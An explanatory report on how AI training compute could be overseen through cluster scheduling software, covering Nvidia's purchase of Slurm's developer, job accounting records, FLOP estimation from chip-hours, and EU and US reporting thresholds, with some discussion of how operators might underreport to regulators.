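# Chipmaker control of workload scheduling software and the oversight of AI compute

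## How a large AI cluster is run, and why its workloads matter to oversight

Companies train large AI models on clusters, groups of linked servers that together hold thousands of specialised chips. A training run, the computation that produces a model or trains it further, can occupy a cluster for weeks. Users usually want more chips than the cluster has, so its operator installs a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns chips to them. The most common scheduler is Slurm. In December 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it was buying SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. According to Nvidia's *Slurm* page, the program runs on more than half of the top 100 machines in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's most powerful computers.

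A regulator who wants to know whether a large training run is under way in a data centre might ask for the scheduler's job records, readings from the tool that monitors the chips, or a signed statement from the chips themselves. All three can now come from one company's products. Economists call this vertical integration, meaning that one firm owns successive layers of a supply chain, here the chip and the software that allocates it. This could make the regulator's job easier, because one firm can make the three sources fit together, or harder, because that firm's mistakes and interests would affect all three. The effect depends largely on what each product records, who runs it and who could falsify the result.

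### Why oversight starts from compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why a government might govern AI through computing power, or "compute". Training at the largest scale is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, few firms make the chips. When the paper came out, TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML made, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip it sells for AI).

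Outsiders can now estimate roughly how much AI computing power exists and who owns it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that the research group uses as its unit. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, and found that Google held the most, mainly in chips of its own design. Nvidia is therefore not the only chipmaker that matters here. Integration goes further at Google, whose parent company designs the chips, owns the data centres and trains leading models in them.

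According to Sastry and colleagues, T. Hwang was among the first to raise the idea of using all this for oversight, in 2018. Shavit (2023) set out a detailed technical design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, in which a prover must show that it follows a rule and a verifier checks. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in their memory. The developer would keep a training record detailed enough to account for those fingerprints, and governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that inspectors could sample them. Shavit measured training runs in FLOP, single floating-point operations, and estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had. The design requires chipmakers to sign only firmware that does the logging. In a footnote, Shavit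 concedes that the chipmaker and the prover might collude to build in a way to switch the logging off.

Regulators have reason to look at workloads as well as hardware, because they can know where chips are without knowing what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that over the year it split its compute about evenly between research and training and inference (running finished models for users). Even if a regulator knows that a cluster is training a model, the hardware doesn't show what the model is for. Shavit notes that a model for public benefit and a model for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

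The case for overseeing AI workloads holds only for large runs. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models may be dangerous at a small scale, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. They also warn that monitoring can leak commercial secrets or concentrate power in the hands of those who do the monitoring.

### The path of a training job

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. When a developer rents chips, it is the customer, and the cloud company is the operator, the party with administrator rights over the machines.

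A job begins as a short script. A typical one, described in *Job scheduling on high-performance computing systems* (Poldrack, 2026), names a queue, the number of servers (or nodes), the memory, a maximum run time and a title for the job, then lists the commands to run. The scheduler needs the figures to find room for the job. It does not need a description of the program's purpose, and the user can choose any title.

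Slurm then puts the job in its queue. Poldrack explains that the usual fair-share rule lowers the priority of people who have recently used a lot of the machine, and that a large job may wait a day or two at busy times. According to SchedMD's documentation, a central controller then assigns nodes to the job, and a small program on each node starts the work and returns its status. The operator's administrators set the limits on each queue and decide whether to keep a database of who ran what. Because Slurm takes plug-ins for most of its functions, records from two sites may look quite different.

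Very large jobs get special treatment. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes training under Slurm at a target scale of 4,096 GPUs on 1,024 nodes. The team set up a dedicated queue, kept spare nodes in it so that a failed job could restart at once, and extended the time limit to 48 hours. Under such a limit, a long training run has to be split into several jobs. Shavit puts the peak rate of an H100 at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 4,096 of them would last at least 28 days, or 15 consecutive 48-hour jobs. Real workloads run below the peak rate. At 40% utilisation (the share of the peak rate that a workload achieves), the same run would take about ten weeks and 36 jobs, and the user can give each job a different title.

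Orchestration is the wider software around the scheduler that deploys, places and restarts workloads and shares out the cluster. Much of it builds on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs in self-contained packages. Slurm suits long queues of big parallel jobs, and a toolkit called Slinky lets it work with Kubernetes. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use Slurm for some tasks, including parts of training, while OpenAI uses another method based on Google technology. Even complete Slurm records from every cluster would therefore miss a good deal of frontier training.

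The driver on each node is the software that lets the operating system use the chip, and it passes the work on. A management tool runs alongside it. Nvidia's tool, DCGM, collects telemetry, the measurements a machine reports about itself, and shows administrators each GPU's health, performance and utilisation. Nvidia's orchestration product, Run:ai, can display the more detailed readings. According to Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics*, these include memory traffic and activity in the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices.

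Such readings can contradict the scheduler's records. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes how researchers at the institute, which manages thousands of Nvidia GPUs, used to reserve chips they might want later by running jobs that did nothing. The scheduler listed these idle chips as taken, so an auditor who multiplied allocated chips by hours would have overestimated how much computation took place.

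The bottom layer is the chip and its firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip's own control processors. This layer belongs to the chipmaker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that an Nvidia GPU in confidential-computing mode accepts only firmware that a trusted authority has signed. New firmware typically arrives bundled with the driver. The checks start from a root of trust, a secret key and fixed code on which all later signed statements depend. On some Nvidia systems, they start from a separate controller made by another company, Microchip. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, likewise has the vendor burn a key into the chip at manufacture and sign the firmware.

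The same key supports attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of its identity and the firmware or software loaded on it. It also supports confidential computing, which runs a workload in a protected area that the operator can neither read nor alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tests a set-up that protects the model's weights and the users' prompts throughout, and lets a remote party check the arrangement before trusting it. An operator that offers confidential computing can see less of the job it is running.

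When a job ends, the nodes report back and the operator can bill the customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what regulators could ask of cloud companies, lists the operator's records at that point as the type of hardware, the hours used, the power consumption, the traffic between nodes and, at some companies, readings from inside the nodes. According to the study, this is enough to tell large-scale training from other work and to estimate the amount of computation. Operators do not normally inspect the code, data or training settings, which the customer holds.

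### Writing the software, running the machine, holding the keys

A chipmaker that buys a scheduler gains one kind of power over clusters, and it is easy to credit it with two others.

A scheduler's developer can influence what the software records and which chips it supports first. Some of the engineers who spoke to Cherney and Nellis fear that Nvidia will write Slurm updates for its own chips before it writes them for those of rivals such as AMD. But developing a scheduler doesn't give a company access to the jobs it schedules. Slurm is open source, each operator runs its own copy, and the job history is stored in the operator's database. A regulator who wanted a list of current training runs would therefore need to ask the operators rather than SchedMD.

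Nvidia can get information about customers' workloads by hosting Run:ai, its workload scheduling software. It also sells a self-hosted version that does not communicate with its cloud, according to Nvidia's *Compliance* page. In the hosted version, Nvidia runs the control plane, the part through which users and administrators manage their jobs. Nvidia then receives workload names, the parameters of each submission, chip and memory readings and users' email addresses, but code, training data and models stay with the customer. The contract terms from Nvidia (2025) add logs and settings to the list, and let its staff scan customers' content for bugs and security flaws. If another company hosted the software, that company would receive the information instead.

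Whoever administers a cluster has the most power over its records. An administrator can leave the accounting database off or alter its contents, and a regulator who distrusts the operator has to consider both possibilities. The firm that writes the scheduling software is sometimes also the administrator. Nvidia's *Product Overview* of Run:ai on DGX Cloud, its rented-cluster service, describes clusters on a cloud company's hardware in which the customer operates some areas and Nvidia operates others.

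Control of the signing keys is also separate from control of the scheduler. Whoever holds the keys decides which firmware a chip will accept and which chips can pass as genuine. Nvidia's announcement of Fleet Intelligence describes a free monitoring service that works with any scheduler. An operator installs a read-only program on its servers, the GPU measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with a key that Nvidia supplies, and an Nvidia service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware. Nvidia would hold the same keys if it had never bought SchedMD, and an operator that stopped using Slurm would still depend on them.

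### Four oversight tasks

Regulators might want four things from a cluster, and these rely on the three powers to different degrees. One is an account of training runs, which means working out how much computation a developer used and whether it went into one large run. The operator holds most of the evidence, in records that the scheduler and the monitoring tools produce. Ownership of the scheduler affects this task more directly than the other three.

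Attesting a workload means getting evidence from the hardware about what it is running. Researchers have proposed going beyond today's attestation to a workload certificate, a signed record of what kind of computation a chip performed. This would let the regulator check a workload without taking the operator's word, though it would have to trust the chipmaker's key.

Location verification also relies on a chip's signing key. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. It adds that inspectors could verify chip locations immediately by visiting data centres and counting the chips, if governments let them in.

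An operator can already cut off a customer that breaks a rule. A hardware-enabled governance mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware that helps verify or enforce a rule about the chip's use. It would shift some of the operator's power to the chipmaker, because the firmware needs the chipmaker's signature. Nvidia has rejected the bluntest version, writing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

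## What chipmakers now own in cluster software

Between 2022 and 2025, Nvidia bought several companies that make software for running clusters. It has since published much of that software under open-source licences. As the developer, Nvidia decides what goes into each new version, but the licences let operators change the software or refuse an update.

### Purchases and releases

Nvidia bought Bright Computing, whose software installs and manages a cluster's servers, in 2022. It then bought Run:ai for about $700 million, according to press reports, and completed the deal in December 2024. Bjorlin's *NVIDIA to Acquire GPU Orchestration Software Provider Run:ai* describes a platform built on Kubernetes that lets a company divide its GPUs among teams, set quotas and priorities, and run several small jobs on one GPU. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that Nvidia was also buying Lepton AI,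 a start-up that rented out GPU servers. Nvidia bought SchedMD that December. The companies did not disclose the price, according to CRN's *Nvidia Bought Slurm's Creator*.

Nvidia made the first big release in April 2025, when it published KAI Scheduler, the part of Run:ai that assigns GPUs to jobs (insideHPC, *NVIDIA Open Sources Run:ai Scheduler*, 2025). On 13 October 2026, it published the source code of the whole Run:ai platform, including its tools for splitting a GPU and managing quotas (Nvidia, 2026).

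In November 2026, Nvidia (2026) added two tools for companies that rent out GPUs through Kubernetes. NVIDIA Kubernetes Engine (NVKE) creates and manages customers' clusters, and NVIDIA Kubernetes Recipes (NVKR) builds the operating-system images and packages that those clusters need. Both are previews that Nvidia does not yet recommend for production use. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nvidia opens NVKE and NVKR to manage Kubernetes on GPU infrastructure* that Nvidia does not expect them to replace the mainstream versions of Kubernetes.

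| Software | What it does | How Nvidia came to publish it | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright Computing's cluster manager | Installs and manages servers | Bought the company in 2022 | Proprietary |
| Run:ai | Shares GPUs among teams and jobs | Bought the company in 2024, published the source code in October 2026 | Open source, with separate Nvidia terms for the packaged download |
| KAI Scheduler | Assigns GPUs to jobs on Kubernetes | Released it from Run:ai in April 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
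| Slurm | Queues jobs and assigns servers to them | Bought SchedMD in December 2025 | GNU General Public License, version 2 or later |
| NVKE and NVKR | Create Kubernetes clusters and build their software | Released previews in November 2026 | Apache 2.0 |

An operator could now use Nvidia's software at every step from setting up an empty server to running a job. Nvidia also sells Mission Control, which it describes as a link between its rack-sized systems and the programs that schedule work on them, including Slurm and Run:ai.

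### How widely operators use it

Slurm is the only one of these products with published figures for its share of large machines. When Nvidia bought SchedMD, it said Slurm ran on more than half of the top 10 and more than half of the top 100 systems in the TOP500. Cherney and Nellis cite SchedMD's estimate that Slurm runs on about 60% of supercomputers worldwide.

These figures are a weak guide to AI training. The TOP500 ranks only machines whose owners run a particular benchmark and submit the result, and many companies never submit their AI clusters. The figures also count each machine equally, so a small university system adds as much to Slurm's share as a national laboratory's largest computer.

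Slurm's position in government computing is easier to document. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in April, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the US Departments of Energy and Defense how much they depend on Nvidia's hardware and software. She cited a requirements document from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The lab expected Slurm to be the main scheduler on a planned system and intended to buy support directly from SchedMD. Specifying one scheduler in a tender makes it harder for the buyer to switch to another later.

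For the newer products, there are only lists of adopters. Nvidia named eight companies that were building the open-source Run:ai into their own products, including the neoclouds Crusoe and Nebius. It named Firmus and SK Telecom as the first cloud partners for NVKE and NVKR. A listed company may run the software on all of its chips or on a few test servers.

### What the developer controls

The developer of a scheduler decides how the program changes. Anyone may propose a change to Slurm, but SchedMD reviews every outside patch before it can enter the official version. Jacobsen (2026) told a meeting of supercomputer users that the team designs major projects together with "key customers" (*CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update*). A regulator who wanted Slurm to record something new would therefore do best to persuade Nvidia or a customer that Nvidia listens to.

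The same control could favour Nvidia's chips. People in the AI industry told Cherney and Nellis that Bright Computing's software performs worse on other companies' chips than on Nvidia's unless the user does extra work. Nvidia dismissed the claim. One engineer suggested testing Slurm by comparing how quickly Nvidia adds support for AMD's next chips with how quickly it adds support for its own networking products.

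Slurm's first major release under Nvidia, which Garey (2026) announced on 26 May, gives some evidence of neutrality. It improved support for Slingshot, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise network that competes with Nvidia's InfiniBand. According to Jacobsen, it also added ways to place jobs on chips wired in a ring or a three-dimensional grid. Google uses such a grid for larger clusters of its own AI chips, called TPUs, while Nvidia's racks use a different layout. The release counts against the fear that Nvidia would immediately drop support for other companies' hardware, but it can't show what Nvidia will do when a rival's chip threatens its sales.

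#### Early access to new chips

A scheduler needs information about how a cluster's chips are connected, because a job placed on poorly connected chips runs slowly. In Nvidia's NVL72 systems, fast links join the 72 GPUs within each rack, and slower links join the racks. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* cites a measurement by the AI company Hugging Face in which training throughput fell by 43% when one demanding kind of traffic moved from the fast links to the slower ones. SkyPilot sells a rival scheduler that takes the rack layout into account, so an outside company can support Nvidia's hardware well once it has access to it.

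Nvidia's engineers get new chips before outsiders do. They tested a full set of cluster software on early units of Vera Rubin, the company's next generation of chips, before its launch. Nvidia (2026) reports that one library did not recognise the new chip, so a program that makes GPUs available to Kubernetes kept crashing. The engineers fixed the library, and the fix went into the program's next official release. Nvidia had decided to donate that program to the Kubernetes community, which gives outsiders more say over the code, but outsiders could not have found this fault without an early chip. When Nvidia bought SchedMD, it promised the company faster access to new systems, and other makers of schedulers have no such promise.

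#### Default settings

The publisher of a ready-made configuration also chooses which records it produces. In November 2026, Nvidia added an inventory of AI workloads to its tested configurations for Kubernetes clusters. Two configurations, both for running trained models on H100s in Google's cloud, turn the inventory on by default, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Adds AI Workload Inventories to Two H100 Kubernetes Recipes* (2026). Users of other configurations for Google's Kubernetes service can turn it on with a single option.

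An operator that accepts the default gets a list of its AI services without having to design one. Nvidia suggests that security teams use the list to find services missing from their internal records, and a regulator might use it the same way. But the list has limited value as evidence. It draws on what users declare about a workload and on status information from the cluster. The tool can write an entry before the workload starts, so an entry does not prove that the workload ran. Administrators also choose which parts of the cluster the list covers.

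#### Support contracts and security fixes

Slurm is free, but many operators pay for help with it. According to Nvidia's *Support Services for Slurm and Slinky*, the price of standard support depends on the number of nodes and GPUs, and customers must run the latest version or one of the two before it. Nvidia therefore gets a figure for the size of each supported cluster, including clusters built with other companies' chips, and operators have a reason to keep installing its updates.

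SchedMD's *Security Policy* lets paying customers learn of a security flaw and request the fix before the public, usually two weeks ahead. The policy was still in use after Nvidia bought the company. In the release notice for Slurm 26.05.4, Tim Wickberg of Nvidia wrote that customers had learned of one group of flaws on 19 August 2026, and SchedMD (2026) published the fixes on 2 September. One of these flaws let staff with limited privileges alter administrators' accounts through the accounting database, which also holds the job history. Operators without a contract had no official fix for it until 2 September.

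#### Signing a release

A software publisher can sign its releases so that users can check where a copy came from. Signing a scheduler gives the publisher much less power than signing a chip's firmware does. A GPU in confidential-computing mode rejects firmware without an approved signature, but an ordinary server will run any copy of Slurm its administrator installs, including one the administrator has changed.

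### What the licences leave to others

SchedMD still offers Slurm's source code to the public under the GNU General Public License on its *Slurm Workload Manager* page. Anyone may read the code, change it and publish a separate version, known as a fork. Nvidia can't withdraw those rights from copies that people already have. Warren's claim that the purchase turns free software into one of Nvidia's proprietary products is therefore wrong about the versions published so far.

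Warren's narrower concern, that Nvidia has not promised to make every future feature open source, is better founded. A company that distributes a modified Slurm must offer the source code under the same licence, but Nvidia could put a new feature in a separate program that the licence does not cover. Closing Slurm itself would be harder, because the copyright notice in SchedMD's code lists "various" holders, and Nvidia would need rights from all of them to issue the whole program on other terms. Outsiders who make large contributions must sign SchedMD's *Contributor Agreement*, which may provide some of those rights.

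The General Public License requires people to share source code only if they distribute the program, so an operator that alters Slurm for use on its own machines can keep the changes secret. An inspector can learn from the public code what the official version records, but the copy in a particular data centre may record less.

KAI Scheduler, NVKE and NVKR use the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A cloud company can build one of these programs into a closed product and sell it, if it keeps the required notices. This makes the software attractive to neoclouds, but their customers may be unable to inspect the version they are using.

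Users can build Run:ai from the source code in its public repository and are then bound only by its open-source licences. Nvidia also offers a packaged version that is easier to install. This version is free and comes without support, but users must accept Nvidia's own software licence and product terms to download it.

A fork also needs people who can maintain it. Warren's letter cites a US Air Force intelligence squadron that looked for Slurm support in 2020, concluded that SchedMD could provide it, and justified the contract as a single-source purchase. Nvidia now employs SchedMD's team. A large cloud company could hire engineers to maintain a fork, but a university or a small neocloud would probably find it easier to accept Nvidia's version, even if it disliked some of the changes.

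### A test case: adding a reporting function to Slurm

If Nvidia decided to add a function to Slurm that notifies a regulator whenever a job uses more than 1,000 GPUs, its developers could write it without anyone's permission. SchedMD considers new functions only for the next major version, and major versions come out every six months, so code finished in January 2027 would reach users around May. Anyone who followed the project could read the code before then.

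Each operator would then have to install the new version. SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* tells administrators to download Slurm and build the packages themselves. Major versions receive support for 18 months, so an operator on the May 2026 version could keep using it until about November 2027 and still get security fixes.

Installing the new version might not turn on the reporting function. Slurm can already send job records to an outside system through a plug-in for Kafka, a widely used program that passes messages between computers. According to SchedMD, an administrator has to add supporting libraries and select the plug-in in Slurm's configuration file. Jacobsen says the plug-in now sends details when a job starts as well as when it ends. Much of the software needed for a reporting function therefore exists, and the operator decides whether to use it and where the records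 go.

Nvidia could switch its new function on by default. An administrator who objected could change the setting, block the outgoing messages at the network's edge, or delete the code and rebuild the program. The licence permits all three. An administrator who wanted to deceive the regulator would more likely leave the function running and split the job into pieces that each used fewer than 1,000 GPUs, or alter the program to report a smaller number.

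Customers who rent a managed cluster have less choice. Amazon's cloud division offers Slurm as a service and decides when to adopt each version. AWS (2026) added the November 2025 version about five months later, on 23 April 2026. If that version had contained the reporting function, Amazon could have removed it, but a customer who disliked it would have had to ask Amazon to do so or move the work elsewhere. Nvidia could keep the function running on clusters it administers.

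Support contracts would give Nvidia some leverage over everyone else. It could refuse to help operators that removed the function, and some would keep it to get early security fixes. Those with the most to hide would be the most willing to give up support. Nvidia could thus make a common reporting tool easily available to the operators of more than half of the top 100 supercomputers, so a regulator wouldn't have to design one for each site. The regulator would still need a law that applies to the operators and some way to check their reports to make them use the tool honestly.

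### How other chipmakers' software compares

Google owns more of its stack than Nvidia does. Besides its chips and data centres, it has its own scheduler, Borg, for internal work. Kubernetes grew out of Google's experience with Borg, but Borg is not public. If Google decided to report its large training runs, it could add a reporting function to Borg everywhere without persuading any outside operator. It could also remove the function without an outsider noticing. An inspector would have no public code to start from, and Google would be the scheduler's author, its operator and the model's developer.

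Amazon also designs Trainium chips and operates the data centres that hold them, but its managed Slurm service depends on software that Nvidia, a competing chipmaker, now develops. Amazon still controls how the service runs and what it records. The April update let customers send more of Slurm's logs to Amazon's storage and monitoring services, and added audit logs for the scheduler. A regulator would learn more about jobs on that service from Amazon than from Nvidia.

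AMD sells chips to operators and has no large cloud business. It publishes software that lets Kubernetes assign its GPUs to jobs, but its customers also use Slurm, as AMD does on a cluster it provides for researchers. AMD therefore depends on Nvidia, a rival, for a program that helps make its chips usable. AMD can write patches for Slurm, but the team that reviews them works for Nvidia.

Huawei, like Google, designs its own chips, called Ascend, and runs a cloud, but it has released more of its scheduling software. It started Volcano, an open-source scheduler for large jobs on Kubernetes, and donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also oversees Kubernetes. In November 2025 Huawei announced Flex:ai, a tool that does much the same work as Run:ai. Nvidia's ownership of Slurm gives it little influence over a cluster that uses Ascend chips and Huawei's scheduling software.

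The leading AI developers do not all use the same scheduler. Google uses Borg, and OpenAI does not use Slurm. Meta uses Slurm for some work, but its engineers have also described an in-house scheduler, MAST, which places training jobs across data centres in several regions. A rule that required records in Slurm's format would suit some developers and force others to convert their records. It would be simpler to specify the facts that every operator must keep, such as the number of chips and the hours used, and let operators choose their scheduler.

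## What a scheduler can show about a training run

The number of chips a job held and how long it held them give a rough estimate of how much computation it did. Slurm records both for every job if the operator has turned on accounting, and administrators read the records with a command called sacct. The fields below come from two copies of its manual, DOKK's *sacct* and an older one on the website of LLNL, a US national laboratory.

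| Field | What it holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Account, User | The project and the person behind the job | The operator's list of accounts |
| AllocTRES | The resources the job received, which can include GPUs | Slurm |
| NodeList | The names of the servers | Slurm |
| Start, End, Elapsed | When the job ran and for how long | Slurm |
| State, ExitCode | Whether the job finished, failed or ran out of time | Slurm and the user's program |
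| JobName, Comment | Free text | Mostly the user |

### From chip-hours to FLOP

An auditor starts by multiplying the number of chips by elapsed time. A job that held 4,096 H100s for 48 hours used 196,608 H100-hours. An auditor who added up only the jobs marked "completed" could miss much of a run. A job that crashed after 40 hours may still have done nearly 40 hours of useful training, because developers save their progress and restart from the last copy. Crashes are common at this scale. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, a GPU failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3.

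The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain whom the EU's AI Act covers, which depends partly on training compute. In an annex, the European Commission (2025) gives developers a formula for estimating it from hardware use:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

The chip's data sheet gives the peak rate, which for an H100 is 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations a second, for the 16-bit numbers common in training. Utilisation is harder to find, because Slurm's standard job record does not include it. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish, and the Joint Research Centre puts utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models.

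The job record doesn't show the number format either. Chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations the same way whatever their precision. An auditor who assumed the wrong format could therefore get an operation count that is off by a factor of two.

A developer can also estimate the total from the design of the model, without any hardware records:

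FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. Running the model forwards takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only those count towards the number of operations.

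### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published the inputs for both formulas when it released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It trained the model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. Training took 30.84 million H100-hours. At the full 989 teraFLOP/s, the chips would have performed 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP in that time, which implies that average utilisation was about 35%.

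An auditor who had only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilisation. A guess of 20% gives 2.2×10²⁵ FLOP and a guess of 50% gives 5.5×10²⁵. Both are well above 10²⁵, the main threshold in the EU's AI Act, and the run would fall below it only if utilisation were under about 9%. The auditor could therefore be confident that Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the EU threshold, but couldn't tell whether it exceeded a threshold of 3×10²⁵.

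For smaller runs, the assumed utilisation can determine whether a run appears to cross even the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A developer reaches that total with 5.6 million H100-hours at 50% utilisation but needs 14 million at 20%, so chip-hours alone can't show whether a run between those figures crossed it. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the uncertain range is 56 million to 140 million H100-hours.

The estimate also needs complete records. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Llama's training used 16,384 H100s for 54 days, which comes to 21.2 million GPU-hours. That is almost a third less than Meta's total, because Meta's 54-day figure described one period of the training. An auditor who mistook that period for the whole run would have estimated 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilisation.

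Even with good data, the two formulas rarely agree exactly. The Joint Research Centre compared them using 23 estimates from Epoch AI and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The centre suggests that developers report both figures, since a large gap may mean that one of them leaves something out. But many developers treat their parameter counts and the amount of training data as trade secrets. Partly for that reason, the centre recommends that regulators rely mainly on the hardware formula, whose inputs are usually less sensitive and which a cloud company could help check.

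### Legal thresholds and who must report

The AI Act puts the duty to report on the model's provider. The Commission's guidelines use two compute thresholds, according to the law firm WilmerHale's note *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Above 10²³ FLOP, the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, it presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds under Article 51 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

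Providers may choose how to estimate training compute, but they must document their method, and the European Commission expects the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours could not meet that standard for Llama 3.1 405B. Guessing that the chips ran at 20% or 50% of their peak speed gives estimates that are each more than 40% away from the figure calculated from the model's design.

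The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk may be out of date. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

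California and New York have set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, covers large developers of models above the same threshold. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to send the state their job records.

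Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Several bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements. All rely on developers' self-reported figures, and none includes an independent technical check of their accuracy.

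### Cloud companies as a second source

The revoked order also gave cloud companies a role in reporting. It covered clusters with fast internal networking and a peak rate above 10²⁰ operations a second, which is roughly the 16-bit rate of 100,000 H100s. The Joint Research Centre says xAI's Memphis cluster was the first to reach that size, in July 2024. Ansari argues that the order showed that such reporting is practical, but notes that nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if a customer tried to mislead the cloud company.

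Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would use their billing records to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold. They would not need to see the customer's code or data. They would also verify each customer's identity, much as banks do. A customer that one company turned away could still divide its work among several others, so regulators would need to combine the companies' figures. Billing records also don't cover developers that own their chips.

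Even within one data centre, a cloud company may not know which jobs its customers are running. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom work for Huawei Cloud, explain that the provider of a training platform can see which machines each customer rents but not how the customer divides them into jobs. A customer can also install its own copy of Slurm on rented machines, and then the job records belong to the customer. The cloud company can still use its billing records to work out the most computing a customer could have done on those machines. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for a year can use at most 87.6 million H100-hours on them.

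Scher and Thiergart propose working down from that limit by a method they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier confirms as many entries as possible, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. At 60% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 4.7 million H100-hours, so the customer with 10,000 H100s would have to account for about 95% of its chip-hours for the year. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to account for a little under half. So compute accounting is much easier when the threshold is high relative to the size of the cluster.

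### What the records leave out

A verifier that tries to confirm those entries from Slurm's records faces several problems. One is that the records list jobs rather than training runs, and there can be a great many jobs. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a public dataset from the Shanghai AI Lab with 880,000 job traces from six months of 2023, or nearly 5,000 a day. The verifier can look for large jobs from the same account that follow one another on the same servers, but this pattern only suggests that they belong to the same training run.

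The jobs may also be in different places. According to SchedMD, sacct by default shows jobs from the cluster where the command is run, or from a group of clusters that the operator has linked. Slurm does not add up the work of unconnected companies. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become a bigger problem as developers get better at spreading one run across several sites. They suggest that sites with as few as 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so a treaty might have to cover fairly small data centres.

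#### Labels and alterations

Because users choose their own job names, compute accounting needs a check on those names. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could re-run part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. They concede that such a data centre would be hard to arrange.

The operator controls the other fields. Ubuntu's *sacct*, another copy of the manual, explains that a configuration setting determines whether Slurm sends its records to a file or a database. When Slurm loses track of a job, it can leave an entry with no end time. A manual on the website of the German university RPTU describes a repair command that closes such entries by setting the end time to when the job was submitted, became eligible to run or started, whichever is latest. A job that ran for two days could then appear to have taken no time. An honest operator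 might run this command after a database failure, so an auditor should ask for a log of repairs as well as the records.

#### Reinforcement learning

Even records that perfectly separate training from inference would give the wrong total for training compute for many models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task, a scoring method rates them, and training adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering users' questions, so the records would count it as inference and leave it out of the training total.

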